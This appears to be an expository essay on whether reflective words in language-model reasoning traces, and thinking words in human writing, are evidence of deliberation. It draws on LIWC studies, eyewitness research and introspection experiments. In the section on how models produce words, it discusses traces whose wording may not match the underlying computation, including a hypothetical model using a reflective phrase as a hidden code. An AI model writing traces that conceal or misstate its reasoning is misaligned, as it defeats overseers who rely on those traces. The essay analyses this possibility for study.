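# Can words of self-reflection in AI model outputs be trusted as evidence of deliberation?

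## What a marker of reflection could be evidence of

Large language models are AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Many now write out their working before they answer a question, using expressions that people use when they think aloud, such as "I realize", "because", "perhaps" and "wait, let me check". A *marker* is a word or phrase like these that presents the writer as thinking. Readers of human prose often take markers as signs that the writer stopped to think. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented* that methods for estimating a model's uncertainty similarly count such words as signs of doubt.

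Suppose someone asks a model what seven notebooks cost at 4 euros each, in a shop that gives three for the price of two. An invented reply might run:

> Seven notebooks are two groups of three, with one left over. A group of three costs 8 euros, so two groups cost 16. The last notebook costs 4. That makes 20 euros. Wait, let me check. Two groups at 8 euros are 16, plus 4 for the last one, which is 20. Yes, the answer is 20 euros.

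The answer is right, and everything after "Wait" repeats what came before it. Real output can look much like this. Kou and colleagues quote Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, writing "Wait, is that correct?" before it goes over a step again. After further training, the model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1." and used "Wait" 36 times in a single solution.

### Three conclusions a reader might draw

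A reader might conclude from the notebook text that deliberation took place, that the written words helped to produce the answer, or that the answer is well reasoned. These are separate claims that are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

Deliberation needs a definition that fits both people and machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes people weighing the considerations for and against their options in order to settle what to do. On one view it sets out, reasoning about what to believe works the same way. That account is about persons with beliefs and intentions. A thinner definition is that deliberation is a process that weighs alternatives or evidence and could change the answer. Using the term this way implies nothing about consciousness. Because the answer only has to be able to change, a check that confirms a right answer may still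 be deliberation, so long as it would have caught a wrong one. The fact that the notebook answer stayed at 20 therefore doesn't show whether the model deliberated. We would have to know what the model would have written after "Wait" if its first attempt had come to 22.

A model can deliberate even when its words of reflection have no effect on its answer and its reasoning is poor. Imagine a model that has to name the larger of two towns. Before it writes anything, its internal computation weighs an airport in one town against a famous football club in the other, and settles on the town with the club, which is the smaller one. The model then writes "Hmm, let me think" and two sentences about population that don't change its choice. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity could be used to predict whether it would call an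 external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. This shows an early decision, as in the example, but not that the model weighed anything in reaching it.

The written words can also shape an answer without any deliberation. Suppose a model was trained on many texts in which "wait" comes just before a correction. It calculates an answer of 20 euros, then writes "Wait" out of habit. That word makes a correction likely whether or not 20 is right, and the model changes its answer to 21. The word caused the change, but the model did not weigh any reasons for it.

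Finally, an answer can be well reasoned even if the model did not deliberate and the words had no effect. If the notebook puzzle and its solution were in the training data, the model may just reproduce the solution. The steps would be true and would support the answer, but the model would have considered no alternative and would have answered 20 without any working.

Some readers will object that an answer recited from memory is not really "reasoned". Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, distinguish having justification for a claim from justifiedly believing it. Justified belief must rest on the reason that justifies it, a connection discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. The best-known hard case comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of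 the last of eight murders because the cards told him so. He then finds a complicated argument for the client's innocence and sees that it is correct, but the case is so horrific that only his faith in the cards can keep him convinced. Lehrer held that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the lawyer bases his belief solely on the cards.

Someone reading a model's written reasoning can check the argument but can't see how the model reached its answer. It is therefore safer to call an answer well reasoned when the written steps are true and support it. Whether the answer came from those steps is better treated as part of the question of whether words of self-reflection are evidence of deliberation.

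Experiments suggest that some of these conclusions can be true when others are false, sometimes within one text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut models' working off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. A single sentence typically moved the model to its final answer, and on average it came nearer the middle of the working than the end. The text after that sentence was full of hedging and re-checking but left the probability of the answer almost unchanged. In many of the texts, the model had earlier held other answers with high confidence and then dropped them. The researchers kept only cases in which the written working improved on an immediate answer, so the finding does not cover questions that a model can answer without any working.

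More writing doesn't guarantee better reasons either. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of human-like biases in language models, no model's bias reliably fell as it wrote more. An irrelevant number planted in the question still shifted the answers at the greatest length the study observed. However, the range of lengths was narrow. The experimenters' limit controlled the amount of reasoning for only one model, Claude, whose reasoning ranged from nothing to several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words).

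### Four kinds of marker

The markers fall into four kinds. The names of the first two come from word-counting software that psychologists use on human texts.

- Insight words name a mental act: "think", "know", "realize".
- Causal words link a claim to a cause or reason: "because", "therefore".
- Hedges weaken a claim: "might", "perhaps", "I think".
- Revision markers announce a second look: "wait", "hmm", "actually".

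The categories overlap. "I think" can report a mental act or soften a claim, and often does both. Researchers also classify markers differently. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) counts "wait", "actually" and "hmm" as hedges, and puts phrases such as "scratch that" in a separate class of self-corrections. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses one long list that includes "okay", "let" and "we". Two studies that report a rate of "hedging" may therefore have counted different words, so comparing their figures requires checking their word lists.

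### How a model produces the words

At each step a language model takes the whole text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, and one token is drawn. That token joins the text, and the model runs again on the longer version. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the cycle as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's question, Sₖ is the text after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "with the new token added at the end". They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets. In each interval she can read the board and add one word, so whatever she will need later has to go on the board. For a model, too, the text is the only thing that passes from one step to the next. (Computers do store some intermediate results to save time, but only results that the model could recompute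 from the text.)

Showing that a model merely copied "wait" from its training data does not show that the word has no effect, because a copied word can still influence the text that follows. If a model writes "Wait" after "That makes 20 euros" instead of stopping, the word becomes part of the input to every later step. This makes whatever usually follows "Wait", such as a second calculation, more likely.

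The effect of a phrase need not match its meaning, though. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each number from the ones before it. The program could instead write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtract ten from each number when it reads them back. It would get the same result, but an onlooker would misread every number. Similarly, they suggest, a model might use "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something other than reconsidering. The example shows that this is possible, but not how often, if at all, real models do it.

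A model's *reasoning trace* is the text it writes while working towards its final answer, and a *reflection* is a passage of the trace that re-examines earlier steps or an answer already reached. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied the traces of DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable model to make its traces public. They found that the model consistently states the problem, breaks it down until it has an interim answer, re-examines or retries that answer several times, and then concludes. Many of the later rounds repeat what earlier ones covered, which the researchers call rumination. They call the traces "thoughts" but say that they do not assume any likeness to human thoughts.

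A model's output can contain words of reflection with very little deliberation. Ai2's *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, the web page for one version of Olmo 3, has a sample trace about a dinosaur and a cow named Moo Moo. After a sentence that names the two animals, the model writes "Hmm, first I need to break this down" and that it will consider the factors involved, followed by a row of dots. It then gives the cow as the winner. The trace shows no factors, though the dots may mark where text was cut.

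Models learn the form of reflection in stages. A *base model* is trained only to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. *Fine-tuning on traces* then trains the model to imitate reasoning traces, usually written by another model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own traces and earns a reward, usually for a correct final answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on these methods, reports that the published recipes of strong open models use imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek-R1 went through this sequence twice.

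The training stages are not always so separate. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of that model's training. After pretraining the model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the developers trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected material, into which they deliberately mixed reasoning traces. The base model had therefore already been trained on such traces before anyone fine-tuned it to reason.

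How far a reader can trust the words depends partly on what each training method rewards. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that imitation raises the probability of every token in the example trace, while reinforcement learning strengthens any trace that ends in a correct answer. So under imitation, the model learns to write "wait" where the example has it, whether or not the word contributed to the reasoning. Reinforcement learning gives the same credit to a "wait" that caught an error and one that did nothing, if both traces end correctly. It can still favour checks that catch errors, but only indirectly, because they produce more correct answers over many attempts.

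### When a word counts as evidence

A marker M is evidence for a condition D only if it appears more often when D holds than when D does not:

P(M | D) / P(M | not D) > 1

This quotient is the *likelihood ratio*. The entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the standard measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Seeing the marker should raise a reader's confidence in D if the ratio is above 1, lower it if the ratio is below 1, and leave it unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1.

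A hypothetical columnist has written 100 columns, 40 after deliberation and 60 in a hurry, and she uses "realize" in every one. The probability of finding the word is 1 for both kinds of column, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also 1. A reader who finds "realize" in a column should still think it 40% likely that she deliberated, the same as before opening it. Even if she means the word sincerely each time, it doesn't help the reader tell which columns she thought through.

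A colleague with the same record uses "realize" in 30 of his 40 considered columns and in 15 of his 60 hurried ones. The probability of finding the word is therefore 0.75 in a considered column and 0.25 in a hurried one, a ratio of 3. Of the 45 columns with the word, 30 are considered, so finding it raises the probability of deliberation from 40% to 67%. Its absence is now evidence too, and lowers the probability to 18%, because only 10 of the 55 columns without the word are considered.

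A conclusion may still be unlikely even when the ratio is good. If this second columnist had deliberated over only one column in a hundred, a ratio of 3 would raise the probability from 1% to about 3%. Doctors face the same problem when a patient tests positive for a rare disease but is still probably healthy.

With language models, a marker's ratio depends heavily on what D stands for. "Wait" could have a high ratio for "there is an error in the steps above" and a ratio of 1 for "the final answer is well reasoned". The ratio is easier to measure for errors, because researchers can plant them. Kou and colleagues give a model two copies of a partial solution, one with an added arithmetic mistake, and compare how often a revision marker appears in the next two sentences. Ratios measured this way belong with the evidence on right and wrong answers. Researchers cannot plant deliberation in the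 same way, so to find out whether it took place, they have to change the trace or look inside the model.

A high ratio can also result from how the markers are defined. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* defines its markers partly as words that are more common in reflective responses than in non-reflective ones, so the ratio for the condition "this response is reflective" is above 1 by definition. That is a reasonable way to choose words for an experiment, but it cannot show that a response that reads as reflective came from deliberation.

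The ratio also differs between writers, and it can change. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes such a change in academic writing. Writing a clear theoretical paper once required much of the thinking it reported, so the text was some evidence that the thinking had happened. AI tools have weakened that link. In terms of the ratio, they have raised P(M | not D), meaning that the same prose now appears more often without the thinking behind it.

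## What counts of thinking words show about human writers

Psychologists have used software to count thinking words in human writing since the early 1990s, and researchers now run the same software on text from language models. The method came out of experiments on health. James Pennebaker describes the usual design in *Writing About Emotional Experiences as a Therapeutic Process* (1997). Researchers randomly assign people a topic and have them write for 15 to 30 minutes a day over three to five days. Some write their deepest thoughts and feelings about an emotional issue that has affected their lives, and the rest write about something superficial, such as how they use their time. In the following months, those who had written about emotional issues tended to go to the doctor less often than the others.

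One experiment suggested that putting a traumatic experience into words mattered in addition to releasing the feelings. Some students expressed a trauma through bodily movement, some through movement and then writing, and some only did exercises. Both groups that expressed the trauma said they felt happier and mentally healthier in the following months, but only the group that also wrote about it had better physical health and grades.

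To learn how the essays of people who benefited differed from the rest, Pennebaker first asked independent readers to judge them. The readers found these essays "smarter" and "more thoughtful", but they agreed poorly with one another. So in 1991 he and his colleagues created a program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), to analyse the essays instead. The program removes the disagreement because it returns the same number for the same essay every time, but this consistency doesn't show that the number measures thoughtfulness.

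Pennebaker, Mayne and Francis then ran LIWC on essays from six writing studies and compared the counts with the writers' later physical health. Health improved more among people who used many positive emotion words, and among people who used a moderate number of negative ones. People whose use of causal and insight words rose over the days of writing also tended to be healthier afterwards, which Pennebaker considered the most important result. In line with this result, judges rated the essays of people who benefited as poorly organised at first and as telling a coherent story by the last day.

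### A rise in thinking words, not a high level

It is easy to remember this finding as "people who use more thinking words do better", but that is a different claim. Baikie, Wilhelm and colleagues (2006), in *Expressive writing for high-risk drug dependent patients in a primary care clinic*, give the formula for the change in a person's word use over four days, which they took from Pennebaker's earlier work:

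change = (3 × Day 4) + Day 3 − Day 2 − (3 × Day 1)

Each day's figure is the sum of the writer's scores for insight words and causal words. Both scores are in standard deviations above or below the average. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.

Suppose an invented writer, Ana, scores 2 on all four days, well above average. Her change is 6 + 2 − 2 − 6, which is 0. Another invented writer, Ben, scores −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so his change is 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 3, which is 5. Ben used fewer thinking words than Ana every day, but his pattern is the one that went with better health. If Ana had filled her first essay with "I realize" and then used fewer thinking words in the others, her change would have been negative.

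We therefore can't use the finding to interpret a single essay, which has no change score. It is also a finding about health. Pennebaker interpreted the rising counts as a sign that people were building a story out of a confused experience, and the judges' ratings give that some support. Building a story may involve deliberation, but a person can also arrive at a tidy account of a divorce by settling on the first explanation that comes to mind. The six-study analysis had no measure that would distinguish these two processes.

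### How LIWC scores a text

Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues, in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007*, explain how the 2007 version of the program works. It looks up each word of a text in a dictionary of almost 4,500 words and word stems. When it finds a match, it adds one to every category the word belongs to. "Cried", for example, adds one to sadness, negative emotion, overall emotion, verbs and past-tense verbs. The program then reports each category's total as a percentage of the words in the text.

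The 2007 LIWC dictionary has 195 entries for insight, 108 for causation and 155 for "tentative", the closest category to hedges, which includes words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "guess". For the psychological categories, three judges reviewed the original lists and kept a word if two of them agreed that it belonged.

In the nine-word sentence "I don't know, because I never think about it," this procedure counts "know" and "think" as insight words and "because" as a causal word. The sentence scores 22% (2/9) for insight and 11% (1/9) for causation. The averages across the six kinds of text in the 2007 manual are about 2.2% and 1.6%. A writer who says she doesn't think about something thus gets about ten times the average insight score. The distortion is smaller in longer texts, but the same sentence would still add half a percentage point to the insight score of a 400-word essay.

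The count can also be zero for text that shows thinking. In "The train was late twice last week. I'll take the bus", the writer gives evidence and bases a decision on it without using an insight word or a causal word.

LIWC's developers know that the program ignores context. *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective* (Hunter and Grant, 2025) reports their defence that words carry psychological information beyond their literal meaning, and that mistakes matter less as the amount of text grows. The second argument works only when the mistakes fall in both directions. If teenagers say "I don't know" more often than their parents, the program will still overstate the teenagers' insight relative to their parents' after a million more words from each.

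The dictionary also changes between versions. Pennebaker's team ran the 2001 and 2007 dictionaries on the same set of over 2,800 texts. The average insight score rose from 1.86% to 2.20% and the average causation score from 0.90% to 1.44%. The old and new scores correlated at 0.86 for insight and 0.83 for causation. The broad category of "cognitive mechanisms", which contains insight and causation, rose from 6.4% to 16.3%, largely because the newer version added everyday words like "and", "with" and "but" to it. Studies that report a rise in "cognitive words" may therefore have counted very different things.

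### Do the words in a category go together?

Psychologists often check a questionnaire by asking whether people who agree with one item also agree with the others. The LIWC manuals apply the same check to words. If "because", "hence" and "therefore" all express a tendency to think about causes, then texts with a lot of one should have a lot of the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σvᵢ/V)

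Here k is the number of words in the category, vᵢ is the variance in the use of word i across texts, and V is the variance of the category's total. When the words vary independently, V equals the sum of the vᵢ and alpha is 0. When they rise and fall together, V is much larger than that sum and alpha approaches 1.

The LIWC manuals compute internal consistency in two ways. One uses each word's percentage of the text. The other, Kuder–Richardson formula 20 (KR-20), uses only whether each word appears. The two methods give very different results for both the 2007 version and the 2022 version, LIWC-22.

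| Category | Alpha from percentages, 2007 | Alpha from percentages, LIWC-22 | KR-20, 2007 | KR-20, LIWC-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Causation | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Tentative | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Researchers commonly want a questionnaire to reach about 0.7. By KR-20 all three categories pass easily, and by the percentage method all three fail.

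The LIWC-22 manual prefers KR-20, the yes/no method, and fairly objects that the percentage method underestimates reliability when some words in a category are far more common than others. "Think" is common and "hence" is rare, for example, so a few frequent words dominate the calculation. But Pennebaker and colleagues concede in the 2007 manual that the yes/no method can overestimate reliability because of the length of texts.

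An invented example shows how large that effect can be. Suppose a category has 100 unrelated words. Each has a 5% chance of appearing in a short text and a 50% chance in a long one, because long texts have more room. Among short texts alone, or long texts alone, KR-20 is 0. In an equal mix, short texts contain about 5 of the words and long texts about 50, and this difference, which comes entirely from length, raises KR-20 to 0.97.

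Text lengths vary widely in real collections. The more than 2,800 texts on which Pennebaker's team compared the two dictionaries averaged 1,688 words, with a standard deviation of 7,697. This variation could account for much of a high KR-20. Cutting every text to the same number of words before calculating KR-20 would show how much.

A low alpha does not invalidate the counts either. According to the 2007 manual, people who have said something once usually move on, so a writer who has just used "because" has less need for "hence". The total can still be a sound record of how often someone offers causes, but the low figures weaken the case for treating it as a measure of one underlying habit of mind.

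### Do the counts match what readers see?

The manual's evidence on this comes from an experiment in which 72 first-year students wrote on three consecutive days. Of these, 35 wrote about their deepest thoughts and feelings on coming to college, and the other 37 described an object or event unemotionally. Four judges then rated the essays on qualities that corresponded to LIWC categories.

For causation, the correlation between the judges' ratings and LIWC's counts was 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This means the two share about 19% of their variation. The manual lists no figure for insight or tentative words. Correlations for other categories range from 0.87 for family words to 0.07 for sadness, so the manual's statement that the counts and ratings "are highly correlated" is true of only some categories. A topic such as family is much easier to recognise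 from single words than a way of thinking is.

The judges also relied only on the essays. Even perfect agreement with them would show only that LIWC captures how an essay strikes a reader, not how the students thought while writing it.

Hunter and Grant checked by hand how LIWC-22 classified each of 2,771 words in posts by eight members of a white nationalist forum. The 15 categories they examined included "cognition", the parent category of insight, causation and tentative words, but not those three categories themselves. Of the words LIWC-22 counted as cognition, 98.5% belonged there, and it found 88.5% of the words that belonged. It did much worse in other categories. Only about half of the words it labelled as auxiliary verbs were used as auxiliary verbs, and it found 42% of the anger words.

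Some misses in the cognition category look arbitrary. The dictionary includes "true" and "false" but not "fact", and "select" but not "selection". A newer feature that recognises short phrases causes a different kind of error. In "I know what you mean", the program counted "you mean" as a cognition phrase, so it didn't count "you" as a social word.

The figure of 98.5% means only that the words LIWC picked out do refer to thinking. "Think" in "I never think about it" would presumably count as a correct match, because it refers to thinking too. Hunter and Grant treat negation as a separate weakness of the program and did not build it into these scores. They acknowledge that their sample was small and unusual. They chose it to find out whether problems existed, reasoning that a few clear failures are enough to show that a tool needs checking.

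### Later studies of the link with health and memory

Some later experiments found the same link between rising counts and improvement. The most relevant to thinking is in *Expressive writing can increase working memory capacity* (Klein and Boals, 2001), which measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Klein and Boals assigned 35 first-year students to write about their thoughts and feelings on coming to college and 36 to write about a trivial topic. Seven weeks later, the first group's working memory had improved more, and larger gains went with increased use of causal and insight words. In a second experiment, 34 students who wrote about a negative experience improved more than 33 who wrote about a positive one and 34 who wrote about something trivial.

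The effect of writing on memory has some independent support. *Working memory capacity can be improved by expressive writing* (2008) reports an improvement five weeks after writing about a trauma, in an experiment with 104 Japanese undergraduates. But Hunter and Shields (2024) found in *Writing About a Stressful Experience Can Impair Visual Working Memory* that such writing made people worse at detecting changes in what they saw and reduced their attention to the task. They compare this to the effect of acute stress, so the benefit may take time to appear. Better memory weeks later is an effect of having written, and doesn't show how much thought went into a particular "because".

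A trial with heart patients also found a link between words and recovery. In *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits*, Hevey and Wilczkiewicz (2014) assigned 121 people who had had a heart attack to write for 20 minutes on three consecutive days, either about their thoughts and feelings on the attack or about daily events in the year before it. Among the 89 who completed the three-month follow-up, those who wrote about the attack reported better health-related quality of life, by 0.42 standard deviations. Writing about the attack had no significant effect on depression or anxiety.

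The title claims that changes in language "mediate" the benefit, meaning that writing helped through those changes. The evidence for this is one set of correlations within the group that wrote about the heart attack. Patients whose use of cognitive words rose more from the first session to the third tended to gain more in quality of life (r = 0.32). With about 41 patients in the calculation, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.57. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because patients who were already recovering may have found it easier to write an orderly account. The cognitive words were counted using LIWC's broad category of cognitive mechanisms, which in the 2007 dictionary includes "and" and "but".

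Procaccia and Castiglioni (2022), in *The mediating effect of cognitive and emotional processing on PTSD and depression*, counted insight and causal words in a study of 77 women who had been abused by a partner. One group wrote about their deepest feelings about the abuse, and the other wrote about its facts. A week after the last session, depression had fallen only in the emotional writing group, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress had fallen more in that group than in the other.

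Their statistical model, however, covers only the women in the emotional writing group, so it does not test whether the words explain why emotional writing worked better than factual writing. It tests whether changes in these women's words explain why those with worse symptoms at the start improved most. The researchers report that the changes explain this fully for post-traumatic stress and partly for depression, but also that the women with worse symptoms showed less improvement in cognitive processing. If the women who recovered most gained least in thinking words, it is hard to see how a gain in thinking words could have driven their recovery.

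The clearest contrary result comes from the pilot study by Baikie and colleagues at a clinic for drug users in Sydney. Participants wrote about a recent stressful event in four 15-minute sessions. The more their use of causal and insight words rose, the more their depression scores tended to worsen (r = 0.589), the opposite of what the researchers expected. Rumination is one possible explanation, since someone who keeps asking why a painful event happened will also write "because" and "understand" more often.

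This result calls for caution too, because only 14 of the 53 people who joined completed the study, and there was no control group. With 14 people, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.85. The researchers examined twenty correlations, so one would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance. Depression scores also fell on average, so some people with "worsening" scores may only have improved less than others.

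Baikie and colleagues cite five earlier publications in which rising use of cognitive words went with better physical health and three in which it did not. They judge the link more consistent in healthy people than in patients. This tally doesn't account for the size of each study or the strength of its result, but it suggests a tendency with many exceptions.

The benefit that the words are supposed to explain is small. Frattaroli (2006), in *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators*, combined 146 trials and found an average effect of r = 0.075. Hevey and Wilczkiewicz give the same result as a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a random person who did the expressive writing would fare better than a random person from a control group about 54% of the time. Writers probably recover differently mostly because of other factors, such as time, treatment or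 support from friends. Those factors could also make a person's essays more coherent, which would produce a correlation between words and health even if the writing had no effect.

### Topic and genre change the counts

The 2007 manual gives average scores for six kinds of text totaling more than 168 million words. The emotional and control essays come from 29 experiments in which researchers assigned the topic at random.

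| Kind of text | Insight words (%) | Causal words (%) | Tentative words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional essays | 3.25 | 1.85 | 2.93 |
| Control essays | 1.31 | 1.28 | 2.31 |
| Articles in the journal *Science* | 1.82 | 2.16 | 1.33 |
| Blogs | 2.17 | 1.42 | 2.65 |
| Novels | 1.99 | 1.02 | 2.16 |
| Conversation | 2.34 | 1.55 | 2.36 |

Because the students were randomly assigned, the gap between emotional and control essays cannot come from differences between the writers. The same student would be likely to use two and a half times as many insight words when writing about a trauma as when describing her plans for the day. She may well think harder about the trauma, but the instructions also ask for her "thoughts and feelings", and it is hard to write about thoughts without words like "think" and "know". The figures don't show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

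Comparing genres makes it even harder to treat a high count of thinking words as a sign of careful thought. Articles in *Science* take months of work and go through peer review, yet they contain fewer insight words than blogs or everyday conversation and only about half as many tentative words as blogs. They do contain the most causal words, as expected of texts meant to explain. Each of these counts fits what the genre requires of its writers. Scientific papers usually report what an experiment found and leave out how the scientists came to understand it.

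Topic can also distort change scores. The usual instructions let people write about a different experience each day, and many participants in the Sydney study covered several topics in a single session. A man who writes about a court date on Monday and his relationship with his father on Thursday may show a sharp rise in insight words without making progress on either. The heart patients all had the same central topic, which reduces this problem, but their instructions also invited them to connect the attack to their childhood and relationships. The study of abused women came closest to holding the topic fixed, since both of its groups wrote about the abuse, but its analysis of word use left out the group that wrote only about facts.

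### One text against many

An average over many texts can be informative even when each score is rough. In the 2007 manual, insight scores within a genre typically have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Suppose researchers collect 40 essays written under one set of instructions and 40 under another, on the same topic and at similar length. Chance would typically move the gap between the two averages by about 0.23 points, so a gap of half a point would be reasonable evidence that the instructions changed how people wrote. To say that the instructions changed how people thought, the researchers would need a separate measure of thinking, such as whether the writers noticed a flaw planted in the material.

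In a 400-word essay, half a percentage point is two words. At the average rate, such an essay contains eight or nine insight words. Even if the writer's tendency to use them never changed, chance alone would make the count vary between about 3 and 14, or from 0.75% to 3.5%. That range includes both the average for emotional essays and the average for plans and descriptions, so a single score is too imprecise to compare a writer reliably with either average.

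The correlations with health are of little use for judging individuals either. If we take the 0.32 correlation from the heart patients at face value, a patient whose cognitive words rose more than average would have about a 60% chance of improving more than average, compared with 50% if we knew nothing about her. Even that prediction would require essays she wrote on different days.

A single text can still be evidence of deliberation if we know enough about its writer. The hypothetical columnist used "realize" more often in columns he had thought through, but we could tell this only because we had a record of which columns those were. The expressive-writing trials recorded health, mood and memory, but not how much thought went into each essay.

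## When people's hedges and reports of thinking match what their minds did

Unlike the expressive-writing trials, eyewitness studies have a record to check people's statements against. Researchers show people a film of a staged crime and ask what happened in it. Because the researchers know what the film contains, they can mark each statement as right or wrong and see which words accompany the mistakes.

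### Hedges and pauses in eyewitness statements

Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019), in *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, showed 22 psychology students a one-minute film of a man stabbing another man at a bus stop. An interviewer asked open questions, such as how the first man was dressed, and afterwards the students rated how sure they were of each detail. Coders marked hedges ("I think", "maybe", "something like that"), filler words such as "well" and sounds such as "uh" in the transcripts. The researchers counted any pause of more than two seconds as a delay.

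Wrong statements contained more hedges and more delays. The study's coefficients imply that a statement had about an 85% chance of being right with no hedges, about 75% with one, and about 61% with two. Since a person who pauses may also be more likely to hedge, the researchers put hedges and delays into one model, along with filler words and the students' confidence ratings. Hedges and delays each still helped to predict accuracy. The odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were half as high with a delay and about 30% lower with a hedge.

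A larger experiment gave a similar result. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, interviewed 56 people straight after they watched a film of an assault and again two weeks later. They analysed 5,918 statements, of which 74% were correct. With confidence taken into account, each hedge multiplied the odds of being right by 0.71 and each delay by 0.84. The article describes the first figure as a 29% fall in the likelihood of being right, but it is a fall in the odds. For a statement with a 74% chance of being right, one hedge would lower the chance to about 67% and one delay to about 71%.

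These differences are too small to show whether any one statement is true. On an index that combined hedges and delays, wrong statements averaged 0.77 and correct ones 0.42, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The two groups overlap a great deal, so people state many mistakes fluently and hedge many accurate memories with "I think".

Sounds like "um" and "uh" were much less dependable. Two earlier studies had found them more often in wrong answers, but the 2019 experiment found no significant difference, and the 2022 experiment found them slightly more often in correct statements. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest an explanation from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Jean Fox Tree, who argue that speakers use these sounds much like ordinary words, largely to manage whose turn it is to talk. A witness may say "uh" because she can't remember the jacket, or because she remembers it well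 and wants to keep her turn while she works out how to describe it.

The usual explanation for why hedges do better is that a weak memory takes effort to retrieve, which makes people pause and hedge, and is also more likely to be wrong. Hesitation therefore tends to accompany mistakes without causing them.

The psychologists Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay tested part of this account by making answers easier to retrieve. They showed people possible answers to general-knowledge questions before a quiz. People later gave those answers faster and with more confidence, even when the answers were wrong. People seem to judge a memory partly by how easily it comes to mind, so anything that makes a false answer come easily can also remove the signs of doubt.

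Repeating testimony might make hedges and delays less useful as signs of accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, half the witnesses wrote down their memories four times between the interviews. Their average confidence in wrong statements rose by 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, while their confidence in correct statements, which was already high, barely changed. At the second interview, both halves of the sample used somewhat fewer hedges and delays, in correct and wrong statements. Hedges and delays still predicted accuracy after two weeks, but Gustafsson and colleagues expect that they would stop doing so if the decline continued for long enough.

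Speakers also differ in how much they hedge. The witnesses randomly assigned to rehearse used more hedges and delays than the others at the first interview, before anyone had rehearsed. It would therefore help a police officer who hears a witness hedge to know how that witness usually talks. Conditions in the experiments were also better for memory than those of a street crime. The witnesses watched in safety, expected questions, had no reason to lie and heard no one else's version of events.

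Even in this strong case, the hedge is evidence of difficulty and error, but not of deliberation. The witness might say "He had, I think, a green coat" after carefully comparing two memories, or from a vague impression she never examined. Someone who took the hedge as a sign of careful thought and trusted the statement more would be adjusting in the wrong direction.

### Voicing a thought and explaining a choice

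A hedge can reveal something about a speaker's mind without describing it, whereas an explanation such as "I chose this one because it is better made" is a description. Two well-known psychology papers appear to conflict on whether to believe such descriptions.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people often cannot report what influenced their judgments. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no.

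In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When later asked to name a detergent, those who had learned this pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Most students could still recall the pairs, yet they explained their answers in other ways, for instance by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

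These answers might be poor memories of a real process, or they might have little to do with memory. An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows helps to decide between the two. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The file varied in whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. All the readers then judged the applicant and estimated how much each of these factors had influenced them. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence a person.

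| Judgment | Readers' reports and actual influence | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The figures are correlations. For intelligence, the readers described the influences on their judgment very accurately, but so did outsiders who had made no such judgment. For the other three qualities, the readers and the outsiders were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on shared ideas about what influences people. They propose that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, a standard that even the readers' reports about intelligence don't meet.

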